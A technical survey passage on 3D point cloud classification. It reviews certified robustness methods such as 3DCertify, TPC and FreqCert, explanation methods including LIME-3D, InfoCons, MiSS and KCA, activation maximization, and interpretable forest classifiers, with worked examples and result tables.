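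Most of the tests used 64 points, 100 test objects and a PointNet without its side networks, because 3DCertify could not compute efficient bounds for them. Among correctly classified objects, 3DCertify proved stability for 95.7% under rotations of up to 60 degrees about the vertical axis. The share was 73.9% for rotations of up to 10 degrees about each of two axes, and 58.7% for up to 5 degrees about each of three. No method can certify an object for which an attack works, and Lorenz and colleagues cite a finding by Zhao and colleagues that 3D rotations succeeded as attacks in 95% of cases with angles as small as 2.81 degrees.

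The same program can certify predictions against small independent shifts of all points, but only if the network has been specially trained. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, the program certified none of the objects for an ordinarily trained PointNet and 22.2% after adversarial training. Training the network to keep the calculated ranges narrow raised the certified share to 91.4%, but accuracy on unaltered objects fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. About 71% of all test objects would then be both correctly labelled and certified.

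### Smoothing over random transformations

Bound propagation needs rules for every layer of the network. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) treats the network as a black box, so it needs no such rules. It applies many random transformations to the object, such as rotations by random angles, and averages the class probabilities the network returns. The averaged classifier's output changes more gradually than the original's as the object is transformed.

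For rotations about a fixed axis, the reason is simple. Turning the object by an angle α before applying the random rotations is the same as shifting the distribution of random angles by α. If α is small, the shifted and original distributions overlap heavily, so the average can't change much. When the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the label is guaranteed as long as

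|α| ≤ (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the average probability of the top label, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 20 degrees, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the term in brackets is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the guarantee covers rotations of up to 25.6 degrees.

When rotations about different axes are combined, their angles do not simply add up. For such combinations, TPC adds random noise to the point coordinates, certifies a small neighbourhood around each of many sample rotations, and shows that the neighbourhoods cover the whole range.

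The table compares certified accuracy for 64-point versions of PointNet on ModelNet40. Twisting turns each horizontal slice of the object by an angle proportional to its height, shearing slides the slices sideways, and tapering makes them wider or narrower. A dash means 3DCertify had no result for that setting.

| Change | Size allowed | TPC (%) | 3DCertify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±60° | 83.8 | 81.0 |
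| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3 | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | 69.2 | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5 | – |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 20.3 |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 23.9 |
| Twist, taper and rotation combined | 20°, 0.2, 1° | 63.1 | 4.6 |

TPC's lead is small for vertical rotation and very large for twisting and tapering. Part of the difference may arise because 3DCertify's results for twisting and tapering, which Chu and colleagues converted from those published by Lorenz and colleagues, seem to come from runs that did not split the range. In the same set of runs, 3DCertify certified only 8.7% of objects for three-axis rotations of up to 1.5 degrees, compared with 72.8% for up to 2 degrees when it split the range.

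TPC's advantage is clearer on large clouds. For clouds of 1,024 points and vertical rotations of up to 3 degrees, its certified accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify. *3DeformRS* (2022), which also uses random smoothing, also found that its certificates did not weaken as clouds grew. However, a smoothing certificate holds only with high probability (99.9% for TPC), whereas 3DCertify's proof is certain. The smoothing certificate also applies to the averaged classifier, which has to process many random copies of each object, and not to the original network, which 3DCertify's proof covers.

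### Later certificates, transformers and detectors

In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) also use voting but form the groups differently. Their method, FreqCert, links each point to its neighbours and breaks the shape down into slow and fast variations across these links, much as sound can be broken down into low and high notes. It then samples 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each made up mostly of points with a similar dominant frequency, and takes a majority vote over the groups' predictions.

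FreqCert's guarantee holds up to a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the point shifts, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Zhou and colleagues report certificates on ModelNet40 for norms up to about 0.12. If the shifts are spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves less than 0.004 on an object with a radius of about 1. Under PGD attacks, accuracy stayed above 70% at a norm of 1.0, more than eight times the largest certified norm. This gap means that either the proof is very cautious or much stronger attacks remain undiscovered.

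FreqCert's proof needs independent checking. Its bounds depend on how close each point is to changing slices, but a point can move without leaving its slice, and an ordinary classifier could react to that movement. The claim to be the first certificate for such shifts is also doubtful, because Chu and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 77.3% in 2022 for ℓ2 shifts of up to 0.1 on 256-point clouds. FreqCert's advance over earlier certificates is therefore uncertain, and the method is limited to single objects.

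PointGuard, PointCert and TPC work with any classifier, so a developer could apply them to a point transformer without a new proof. However, their main experiments used PointNet and DGCNN, and certified accuracy depends on how well the chosen network classifies small subsets or transformed copies of a point cloud. Bound propagation would need precise rules for attention layers.

3D object detectors are harder to certify, because a useful certificate would have to prove that no pedestrian disappears, no false obstacle appears and no box moves too far. Even attack tests are scarce. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found very few studies of adversarial robustness in LiDAR-only detectors, all limited to older models.

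### Certified labels that are wrong

Each certificate applies only to the changes it specifies. A model's label for an object certified against 18 modified points may still change when the object is rotated by 5 degrees, and a rotation certificate does not cover the addition of even one point. Chu and colleagues certified some combinations of transformations, but these combinations must be chosen in advance.

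The software that computes a certificate can also introduce errors, because computers round numbers and a proof that assumes exact numbers may then fail. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this for simple fully connected networks by verifying the certifier's code, although some rounding problems remain.

A deployed system has only the cloud it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certificate for that cloud covers 18 modified points and the attacker modified no more than 18, the original cloud would have received the same label. But the system cannot check how many points the attacker modified or whether the label is correct. A wheelchair labelled "chair" could have a valid certificate, and certified accuracy excludes such errors only because the researchers know the true labels.

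A certificate also doesn't explain why the model chose a label. The toy network's "table" label is proven stable for rotations of up to 20 degrees, even though its rule checks only one coordinate. A classifier that recognised the chairs in ScanObjectNN by the desks behind them could still be certified on every one of those scans.

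## Methods that explain a single prediction

To test whether a classifier relies on the desks behind chairs to recognise the chairs, an experimenter can remove the desk and check whether the label changes. Most methods that explain a single prediction run or estimate a version of this test for each part of the input. In a photograph, the experimenter can cover the desk with a grey patch, which adds little new content. A point cloud has no equivalent of grey, because every point is a position in space and no coordinates can represent missing content. The experimenter has to delete, move or replace the points, and each option creates a new shape.

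### Removing part of a point cloud

The simplest way to remove part of a point cloud is to delete its points, as Tan and Kotthaus do in their explainer, LIME-3D. PointNet can process the smaller cloud because max pooling works on any number of points. But deleting a chair's backrest leaves a stool, so a lower "chair" score may reflect the new shape as much as the missing part.

Zheng and colleagues (2019) moved points to the centre of the cloud instead of dropping them. They reasoned that the outer points give an object its shape, while points near the centre hardly matter. However, a clump of points at the centre can strongly affect the prediction. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PointNet labels a cloud with all 1,024 points at the origin as a guitar, with 99.2% confidence.

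Mulawade and colleagues point out another problem with moving points to the centre. If the points of a chair's seat and backrest are moved there, they form a clump between the legs that acts like an extra part. Their own method moves the points onto a randomly chosen point of the remaining object. When they did this with the wings of an aeroplane, all 16 of the classifier's outputs were the same whether the wing points went to the tail or the fuselage. But their classifier is based on PointNet, where max pooling guarantees this result. A copy of an existing point cannot raise any maximum, so moving the points has the same effect as deleting them. In DGCNN, hundreds of copies at one position would replace the real neighbours of the points around them.

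*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) replaces the removed region with a patch of surface from a training object, scaled and positioned to fit. This keeps the number of points the same and leaves no hole, but the patches may preserve the original outline. InfoCons leaves the coordinates unchanged and adds random noise to the numbers the network computes for unimportant points. This creates no new shape but requires access to the network's internals.

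### Gradients and feature sizes

A gradient measures how fast a score changes when an input value changes slightly, so it can rank points without removing any. Zheng and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of moving a point to the centre:

score = −(∂L / ∂r) × r^(1+α)

L is the network's loss for the correct label, r is the point's distance from the centre, and α adjusts for the size of the object. The score is positive if moving the point inwards would raise the loss. A gradient only describes small movements, so the method deletes a few high-scoring points at a time and recalculates the scores before deleting more.

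The distance factor gives more weight to points far from the centre. With α = 1 and a gradient of −0.1, a point at distance 0.5 scores 0.025 and one at distance 1 scores 0.1. High scores gather at the corners of objects, in similar places for networks of very different design, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the centre.

Max pooling causes a separate problem by giving many points a gradient of zero. In the toy network from the first section, the label depends on the largest x value. Point A supplies that value, so the gradient is zero at B, C and D, even though C would supply the largest value if A were missing. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, prove that in a PointNet without side networks, with N input points and F pooled entries, at least N − F points have a gradient of zero. With 2,048 points and 1,024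 entries, at least half the points have a gradient of zero, so gradients cannot rank them against each other.

Integrated Gradients, the method behind the one-point attack, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline b to the real input x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( b + t(x − b) ) / ∂xᵢ dt

F is the score of the class, and each xᵢ is one coordinate of one point. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), so they explain the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Suppose F is the largest x value in the toy network. If the baseline puts all four points at x = 0, A receives an attribution of 0.9 and the other points receive none. If the baseline puts them at x = 0.6, A receives only 0.3.

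For images, a common baseline is a black picture, which contains no object. PointNet classifies a cloud with every point at the origin as a guitar with nearly 100% confidence, so this cloud is a poor equivalent of the black picture. With it as the baseline, attributions for a chair would explain how the chair's "chair" score differs from that of a cloud classified as a guitar.

Other methods make heatmaps from a network's internal features. Tayyub's 2022 method takes gradients at the last feature layer and builds the heatmap piece by piece as it drops points.

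Levi and Gilboa's 2024 method, Feature Based Interpretability (FBI), needs no gradients. It scores each point by adding up the absolute values of its features just before pooling, so it also ranks points that currently have no effect but could replace a missing critical point. In the toy network, the FBI scores are 1.2 for A, 1.8 for B, 1.1 for C and 1.0 for D. B ranks first, although the label depends only on A, because FBI scores don't depend on what the classifier does after pooling.

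Levi and Gilboa report that FBI takes 0.003 milliseconds per object, compared with 40 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients on PointNet. The FBI figure evidently excludes the time the network itself takes. They also used FBI to compare an object's features before and after rotation. The scores changed by an average of 1% in LGR-Net, a network designed for rotation invariance, and by 2,873% in PointNet. Accuracy on the rotated objects was 91.1% for LGR-Net and 59.1% for PointNet.

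### Surrogate models

LIME-3D needs only the network's outputs. It approximates the network near one input with a linear model, called a surrogate, that a person can read. It adapts LIME, a method first used on images and text, as follows:

1. It chooses starting points spread across the object and groups the other points around them by k-means clustering. Each group is a superpoint, and the recommended number is 128.
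2. It deletes random sets of superpoints to make 1,000 altered clouds.
3. It runs the network on each altered cloud and records the score of the class it predicted for the original object.
4. It gives each altered cloud a weight, which is larger when fewer superpoints are missing.
5. It fits a linear model to the recorded scores.

The fit minimises

Σ w × [ f − (c + a₁z₁ + … + a_K z_K) ]²

where the sum runs over the altered clouds, w is a cloud's weight and f is the network's score for it. Each z is 1 if the superpoint is present and 0 if it is missing. The constant c and the coefficients a come from the fit, and each coefficient is the attribution of one superpoint.

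Imagine a chair with four superpoints: the backrest, the seat, the front legs and the rear legs. Suppose the network gives "chair" a score of 1 if the backrest and at least one pair of legs are present, and 0 otherwise. Fitting the linear model to all 16 combinations, with equal weights for simplicity, gives these attributions:

| Superpoint | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Backrest | 0.75 |
| Front legs | 0.25 |
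| Rear legs | 0.25 |
| Seat | 0 |

The constant is −0.25, so the linear model correctly predicts a score of 1 for the complete chair. But it predicts 0.5 for the backrest alone, which the network scores as 0. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent the rule "backrest and at least one pair of legs".

The approximation is also rough on real networks. Tan and Kotthaus found that the linear model accounted for only about 35% of the weighted variation in PointNet's scores with 128 superpoints, and 88% when every point was its own superpoint. But the second model has more coefficients than the 1,000 altered clouds can determine, so its closer fit is not evidence of a better explanation. In large superpoints, by contrast, points that raise the score and points that lower it can cancel out.

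Tan and Kotthaus also used LIME-3D to study errors. In two bathtubs that PointNet misclassified, the tap had the highest attribution for the wrong label. They suspect this is because few bathtubs in the training data have taps.

The weights in step 4 make a large difference. KernelSHAP, another surrogate method, gives high weights to clouds with very few superpoints left. Tan and Kotthaus suggest that it performed worse than LIME-3D because such clouds hardly resemble an object. SMILE, applied to point clouds in 2024, keeps the random deletions and the linear fit but calculates the weights from statistical distances between the original and altered data. Two clouds missing the same number of superpoints can therefore have different weights.

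### Parts that a person would recognise

A k-means superpoint may contain half an armrest and a corner of the seat. Mulawade and colleagues found that the explanation can also depend on how many superpoints the user asks for. With three superpoints, the top of a chair was its most important part. With more, the most important part became a front corner of the seat or the bottom of a leg.

The alternative method uses segmentation networks, trained for each type of object, to divide the object into parts. An optional clustering step separates paired parts, such as wheels or wings. The method then gives each part two scores. For the absence score, it removes the part by moving its points onto the rest of the object, and takes the absolute change in the class score. For the presence score, it keeps only that part and measures how far the class score is from its original value.

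For four aeroplanes with two engines each, removing the wings changed the score most, but for four with four engines each, removing the fuselage had the larger effect. Mulawade and colleagues suggest that four engines, which stayed in place when the wings were removed, preserved more of the aeroplane's shape than two did.

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. For the imagined chair, the absence score is 1 for the backrest and 0 for each pair of legs, because the other pair remains. The presence score is equally poor for every part, since none is enough alone. The absolute change also hides whether a part supported the label or counted against it.

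The method also depends on the accuracy of the segmentation networks, which was between 65% and 80%. Without human help, it uses the segmentation network for the predicted class. If the classifier mistakes a chair for an aeroplane, the method will try to segment the chair into wings and a fuselage. It is therefore least reliable when the classifier is wrong, and users may want an explanation most in those cases.

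### InfoCons

InfoCons looks for points that are informative about the label and form a part that a person would recognise. The method is based on mutual information, I(A, B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For an object x, a subset C of its points and a label y, it aims to maximise

I(C, y) − β × I(x, C)

The first term favours subsets that help predict the label. The second penalises subsets that keep more of the object than necessary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how β affects the choice of subset for a chair, using imagined values in bits. Its last three columns give the value of the formula.

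| Subset | I(C, y) | I(x, C) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chair | 3.0 | 10 | **2.90** | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| Backrest and legs | 2.8 | 4 | 2.76 | **2.4** | −0.4 |
| One leg | 1.0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | **0.2** |

With a small β the best subset is the whole chair, and with a large one it is a single leg.

These quantities are hard to calculate for a real network, so Li and colleagues train a small explainer network to optimise an approximation. The explainer reads the features z from a layer of the classifier and returns a mask m of values between 0 and 1. The classifier then continues with altered features:

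z′ = m × z + (1 − m) × ε

Here ε is random noise with the same average and spread as the features. A mask value near 1 keeps a feature, and a value near 0 replaces it with noise. The training loss is the classification loss plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered features and pure noise. The explainer therefore learns to keep the features useful for classification and replace the rest. A point's score is the average of its mask values.

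An earlier version of the method multiplied the features by the mask without adding noise. This worked for PointNet, but in PointNet++ nearly every point received a high score because each feature contains information about neighbouring points. Filling in the masked portion of the features with realistic noise lets the explainer reduce one point's contribution with less disruption to the rest of the calculation.

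The explainer for DGCNN took about an hour to train and then about 0.01 seconds to explain one object, compared with 4.5 seconds for LIME-3D with 1,000 altered clouds. In one example, a classifier labelled a bench "sofa". The highest-scoring points traced the outline of a sofa, and the lowest-scoring points lay on the seat, which sofas and benches share.

Such pictures are most of the evidence that the selected points form meaningful parts. The objective does not require high-scoring points to be neighbours or to belong to the same part. Li and colleagues also chose the layer by hand for each of eight networks. For the transformer PCT, they show failures where adjusting β and the size of the explainer did not produce a recognisable part.

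Deletion tests give better evidence that the classifier uses these points. Deleting the 500 highest-scoring points out of 1,024 reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 73.5%. However, Li and colleagues caution that accuracy may drop in such tests because the damaged cloud no longer resembles the training data.

### MiSS

MiSS searches for a smallest set of superpoints that preserves the prediction. Attribution scores do not identify such a set. The backrest of the imagined chair has three times the attribution of either pair of legs, but the network does not classify the backrest alone as a chair.

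For a set C of superpoints, let P(C) be the object with C kept and every other superpoint replaced at random. C is a minimal sufficient set for the label y if

Pr[ f(P(C)) = y ] ≥ τ, and
Pr[ f(P(D)) = y ] < τ for every smaller set D contained in C.

The user chooses the threshold τ, which is 0.85 in the experiments on point clouds. The replacements are parts of 32 training objects, rotated and shifted slightly at random. Unlike the certificates in the previous section, which cover every change within a limit, this definition allows up to 15% of the random replacements to change the label.

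Xing and Lagniez divide each ModelNet40 object into 16 superpoints and consider sets of up to six, which gives 14,892 possible sets. For ShapeNet objects, with 40 superpoints and sets of up to five, there are 760,098. Testing them all would take too long, so MiSS alternates between proposing a set and testing it:

1. It tests each superpoint alone.
2. It fits a linear model to all the results so far, to estimate how much each superpoint helps preserve the label.
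3. A MaxSAT solver proposes a new set. Such a solver makes many yes-or-no choices at once, obeying every hard rule and as many weighted preferences as possible. Here, the rules limit the size of the set and exclude those already ruled out, while the preferences favour small sets of helpful superpoints.
4. MiSS replaces the other superpoints at random and runs the classifier on up to 500 altered clouds, in batches of 100. It accepts the set once a statistical lower bound on the share of unchanged labels exceeds 0.85, and rejects it once the upper bound falls below 0.85. If neither happens, the observed share decides.
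5. If the set fails, MiSS rules out that set and all its subsets. If it passes, MiSS looks only for smaller sets.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no candidates remain or 60 seconds have passed.

The search may skip small sizes at first, but it checks them before reporting a set as the smallest possible. If time runs out, it returns the smallest set that has passed so far.

When a set of six superpoints fails, MiSS rules out its 62 smaller non-empty subsets without testing them. This assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding original parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Real networks may violate this assumption. Given an object labelled "plant", a network might keep that label for the leaves alone but classify the leaves and pot together as "flower pot". If MiSS tested the larger set first, it would wrongly rule out the leaves. The guarantee that MiSS finds a smallest set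 also assumes that every statistical test gave the right answer.

Suppose that a random patch sometimes passes for a pair of the imagined chair's legs, so the backrest alone keeps the "chair" label in 45% of tests. The other three parts each keep it in at most 10%, so all four fail. MiSS then tests the backrest with the front legs, finds that they keep the label in 93% of tests, and returns this pair. The backrest with the rear legs might do equally well, but MiSS does not search for a second set of the same size.

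For the chair, LIME-3D estimates each part's average contribution and gives both pairs of legs the same attribution. MiSS finds one sufficient combination of parts, from which a user could wrongly conclude that the rear legs are useless. Its result also depends on the threshold, since the backrest alone would be sufficient with τ = 0.4.

Xing and Lagniez compared MiSS with four methods that explain predictions as if-then rules. They had to adapt methods designed for other types of data, such as tables. Precision is the share of random replacements that leave the label unchanged, and coverage is the share of randomly drawn sets of superpoints that contain the explanation.

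| Dataset and network | MiSS precision (%) | Best competing precision (%) | MiSS coverage (%) | MiSS time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 87.01 | 65.82 | 14.88 | 39.00 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 90.18 | 84.76 | 32.12 | 20.01 |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 94.98 | 94.78 | 45.15 | 36.09 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 97.19 | 96.07 | 46.29 | 20.90 |

MiSS has clearly higher precision than the other methods on ModelNet40, although it also tests for precision during its search. On ShapeNet, all the methods have similar precision.

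The reason is probably that the replacement patches preserve the object's outline, because MiSS scales and positions them to match the originals. If a random draw includes each superpoint with probability 0.5, as the published settings indicate, an explanation with one superpoint has a coverage of about 50%, and one with two has about 25%. Coverage on ShapeNet is near 45%, so most explanations there consist of a single superpoint out of 40. So small a region seems unlikely to be enough on its own to identify most objects.

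Replacing every superpoint and counting how often the label stays the same would test this directly. MiSS never does so, because its test automatically rejects the empty set. The high precision on ShapeNet is therefore weak evidence that the selected regions matter. The paper's appendix also describes a different replacement method, which draws points from nearby superpoints that were kept, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

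Stopping at the first sufficient set reduces the time for PointMLP on ShapeNet from 36 seconds to 4, with almost the same precision. Most of the 36 seconds is therefore spent looking for a smaller set.

### Motion and shape in point cloud sequences

A depth camera records a person as a sequence of point clouds. A model might label a clip "high arm wave" because of the arm's motion or its shape. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026) introduces a method, KCA, that separates the two using only the model's outputs. The sensor samples new points in every frame, so individual points cannot be tracked over time. KCA instead tracks 12 regions of the body and replaces all of a region's points at once.

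For each region, KCA compares four versions of the clip. The scores in this table are imagined values for an arm.

| Version of the region | Motion | Shape | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | 5.0 |
| Frozen as in the first frame | removed | kept | 2.0 |
| Clump of points that follows the region's path | kept | removed | 4.0 |
| Clump that stays in place | removed | removed | 1.5 |

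Removing the motion lowers the score by 3.0 if the arm has its real shape and by 2.5 if it is a clump. KCA averages the two, and does the same for shape:

motion = ½ × [ (5.0 − 2.0) + (4.0 − 1.5) ] = 2.75
shape = ½ × [ (5.0 − 4.0) + (2.0 − 1.5) ] = 0.75

Together they equal 3.5, the total drop from the original to the static clump. Motion accounts for 79% of it.

If an arm spans several regions, altering one may have little effect because the others still show the movement, as with the two pairs of chair legs. A second version of KCA therefore alters many regions at once in 256 random combinations and fits a linear model with terms for each region's motion, its shape and the interaction between them.

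Wang tested KCA on models trained on MSR-Action3D, a collection of 567 depth videos of 20 actions. To create cases where the relevant cue was known, Wang altered the right arm in real clips. The two classes differed only in the arm's speed (normal or a quarter of normal) in one task, and only in its thickness (normal or triple) in the other. The table gives the share of the arm's importance that KCA attributed to motion.

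| Network | Classes differ in motion | Classes differ in shape |
|---|---|---|
| P4Transformer | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| PSTNet | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Mamba4D | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The motion share was higher for the motion task on all three networks, one of which uses attention, one convolution and one a state-space design. But training P4Transformer on the motion task was unreliable. The network did better than chance in only three of six runs, and the difference between the tasks was statistically clear in two of those three.

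KCA's heatmaps are also less stable than those of Integrated Gradients when the sensor samples the same scene again, partly because KCA divides the body into new regions each time. The average rank correlation between maps was 0.62 for KCA and 0.92 for Integrated Gradients.

These results also depend on how a region's absence is represented. When Wang deleted a region instead of replacing it with a static clump, a model that used only shape appeared to rely on motion for 49% of its decision. Freezing an arm in one pose also gives it the wrong pose in most other frames. When only the arm's thickness distinguished the classes, motion still appeared to account for about 60% of the arm's importance in P4Transformer and Mamba4D, and some of that may be a response to the changed pose.

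## Explanations of a whole model, and classifiers designed to be readable

A heatmap for one chair does not tell a user what a network has learned about chairs in general. Activation maximization tries to fill this gap by searching for the input that scores highest for a class:

x* = argmax a(x)

Here x is a point cloud and a(x) is the network's score for the chosen class, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The search keeps the network's weights fixed. It starts from some cloud and repeatedly moves the points in the direction that raises the score fastest. An adversarial attack is almost the same search, but it starts from a real object and stops once the label changes.

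### Why no shape appears

The toy network shows why this fails on point clouds. If the score for "table" is the largest x value, only point A has a gradient. Each step moves A further out while B, C and D stay where they are, so the score can rise without limit even though the cloud never looks like a table. In Tan's experiments on PointNet, most of the points left behind clustered near the centre.

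Constraints from image research did not help. Penalising large values, blurring and smoothing each cut the average class score from 16.6 to about 6, and none produced a recognisable object. Starting from the average of a class's test objects also failed, because points have no fixed order and averaging them mixes unrelated points into a clump in the middle. Starting from a single real object produced a good outline, but the outline came from that object rather than from the network.

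### Generators that supply realistic shapes

Tan's first remedy was an autoencoder. This pair of networks learns to compress an object into a short code, here 128 numbers, and to rebuild the object from it. The search then changes the code instead of the points:

x* = G(z*), where z* = argmax a( G(z) )

G is the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds objects from the code z. Because G has learned to produce complete objects, the search can no longer move a single point away from the rest. A second version adds a discriminator, a network that tries to distinguish rebuilt objects from real ones, to make the results more varied. A third also adds noise to the autoencoder's weights during training.

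To rank the versions, Tan proposed a composite score, PC-AMS:

PC-AMS = m-IS − ( ln FID + ln CD ) / 2

m-IS is meant to measure variety among the synthetic objects of one class. FID compares their PointNet features with those of real objects, and CD is the Chamfer distance from the synthetic objects to real ones. For the plain autoencoder, the score is 1.085 − (ln 0.016 + ln 0.044) / 2 = 4.71.

| Method | m-IS | FID | CD | PC-AMS |
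|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, random start | 1.081 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 3.85 |
| No generator, start from a real object | 1.015 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 3.57 |
| Autoencoder | 1.085 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 4.71 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator | 1.124 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 4.37 |
| Noisy autoencoder with discriminator | 1.461 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 4.89 |

The score ranks the unrecognisable clouds from a random start above the clear outlines from a real object because of FID, which Tan found cannot distinguish real objects from random points once the points are spread widely enough. Tan added CD to compensate, but the formula averages the logarithms of FID and CD, so a good FID can still offset a poor CD.

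m-IS has a different flaw. It compares the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to pairs of synthetic objects from the same class. Ten very different tables that the classifier all labels "table" with complete certainty would get 1, the lowest possible value. The value rises only when the probabilities differ, for example because the classifier doubts some of the objects. In a later comparison by Tan, the noisy autoencoder's objects had an average log probability of −0.60 for their intended class, which corresponds to about 55%. The plain autoencoder's objects had about 91%. Without m-IS, the plain autoencoder would rank first, by 3.63 to 3.44.

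Synthetic objects can still help check a dataset. PointNet classified several objects labelled "plant" in ModelNet40 as vases, even though its synthetic plant and vase both looked right. The misclassified objects turned out to be plants in vases, so the problem was the labels.

The second remedy replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into objects step by step. In *DAM* (Tan, 2024), generation starts from random points and takes 250 steps, and at each step the classifier's gradient moves the points towards the chosen class. A classifier trained on finished objects gives poor guidance on near-random clouds. DAM therefore starts with a copy of the classifier trained further on noisy objects, and gradually shifts to the original. The method scored 5.68 on PC-AMS and took about 12 seconds per object, compared with 48 to 459 seconds for the autoencoder versions.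 Higher m-IS accounts for 0.32 of DAM's 0.79-point lead over the noisy autoencoder.

Both remedies use a generator trained on real objects, which can produce a recognisable shape by itself, so the picture may show what the generator learned about tables rather than what the classifier learned. This is especially likely with DAM, because its generator also receives the class label and could probably produce a vase without any guidance from the classifier.

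Tan tested this objection on the plain autoencoder in *Flow AM* (2024), switching off each of PointNet's parameters with a 50% probability. This left the network almost unable to classify, but the autoencoder still produced a well-formed bed, so a user looking at it would not have noticed that the classifier was broken.

### Do the intermediate layers record contours?

The third remedy, which uses no generator, appears in *Flow AM* and again in a 2025 study of object contours that is also a chapter of Tan's dissertation. In the 2025 study, Tan first looked for where in PointNet an object's outline might be reflected. For every test object, Tan recorded the activations of each layer, meaning the numbers it outputs, and compared them with those for another object of the same class and for one of a different class. Tan measured similarity by rank correlation and averaged it over the test set.

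Apart from the last two layers, which mainly reflect the predicted label, fully connected layers in the two side networks showed the largest gap between same-class and different-class pairs. Layers that process each point separately differed widely even within a class.

Tan then compared three kinds of cloud that PointNet assigned to the same class with high confidence: real objects, objects from the autoencoder, and shapeless clouds from unconstrained activation maximization. In the same side-network layers, the autoencoder's objects resembled real ones, while the shapeless clouds differed from real objects about as much as objects of another class did. The final layers were nearly identical in both comparisons. Tan concluded that the intermediate layers learn contours, and presented this as a counterexample to the view that PointNet decides by critical points.

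The resulting method pulls these activations towards those of real objects during the search. It minimises

−a(x) − (1 − β) Σ w × cos( m, h(x) ) + β × C(x) + R(x)

The sum is over the chosen layers, where h(x) is a layer's activation for the synthetic cloud, m is that layer's average activation over real test objects of the class, and w is a weight. C spreads the points out, R keeps them within the normal range of coordinates, and β is 0.1.

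| Method on PointNet | Class score | CD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.6 | 0.324 | 0.176 |
| Aligned activations | 16.7 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Autoencoder | 10.5 | 0.044 | 0.016 |

The aligned clouds have recognisable outlines, and their class scores are within 0.1 of those from the unconstrained search. When Tan damaged PointNet as before, the outlines were no longer recognisable, so they depend on the classifier.

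This answers only part of the objection, because although the method needs no outside generator, it still takes information about real shapes from the average activations of real test objects. Tan argues that this is acceptable because image methods also use real images. Recovering an outline from activations shows that the layers retain information about the outline, but not that the classifier uses it to choose a label.

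Tan's own results suggest that PointNet does not need a realistic outline to classify a cloud. PointNet classified the shapeless clouds with very high confidence. When Tan removed the alignment term, the search produced roughly spherical clouds, and PointNet still gave the intended class a probability of about 99%. These results fit the critical-point view at least as well as the contour view.

The choice of layers is also doubtful. The side networks bring objects into a standard pose, so their activations may reflect orientation or proportions as well as contours. PointNet also loses only about two percentage points of accuracy without them. In the published settings, the weights for the first side network are close to zero, although one of its layers had one of the largest gaps. The heaviest weight is on the second-to-last layer, which the study had set aside because it reflects the prediction.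 A more direct test would be to alter the supposed contour activations in real objects and check whether the labels change.

Of the architectures Tan tried, only PointNet and PointNet++ showed the pattern. The method also produces little variety, because adding noise to get different chairs spoiled the shapes.

### Classifiers that a person might read

An alternative is to build a classifier whose calculation a person can follow. PointHop (2020) and Fractal Projection Forest (2023) both end in a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to numerical features, so how much of the calculation a person can understand depends on what the features mean.

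PointHop computes its features from the relations between neighbouring points. Tan, who designed Fractal Projection Forest, argues that people cannot understand these features, even if they can follow the decision trees.

Fractal Projection Forest uses simple counts and statistics instead:

1. It projects the cloud onto the three axes and the three planes between them.
2. It divides each projection into windows of equal size, and repeats this with 30 sizes.
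3. For each size, it records statistics such as the number of occupied windows, the average number of points in a window and the spread of the points.
4. It adds the same statistics for rotated copies of the object and passes everything to the forest.

The toy cloud has points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on the x-axis. If the axis is divided into windows of width 0.5 starting at zero, two windows are occupied, with two points each. With windows of width 0.25, four are occupied, with one point each. If all four points lay between 0.10 and 0.16, only one window would be occupied at either width. The counts therefore describe how spread out an object is at different scales.

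Tan compared both forests with neural networks. Prediction times are for one ModelNet40 object on a laptop processor.

| Classifier | ModelNet40 (%) | ScanObjectNN, hardest version (%) | Prediction time (ms) | Size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointHop | 87.3 | 54.2 | 2.8 | 3,160 |
| Fractal Projection Forest | 86.3 | 68.8 | 0.12 | 76.1 |
| PointNet | 90.4 | 68.0 | 1,220 | 39.8 |
| DGCNN | 92.7 | 78.1 | 390 | 6.9 |
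| PointMLP | 93.8 | 85.4 | 830 | 101.3 |

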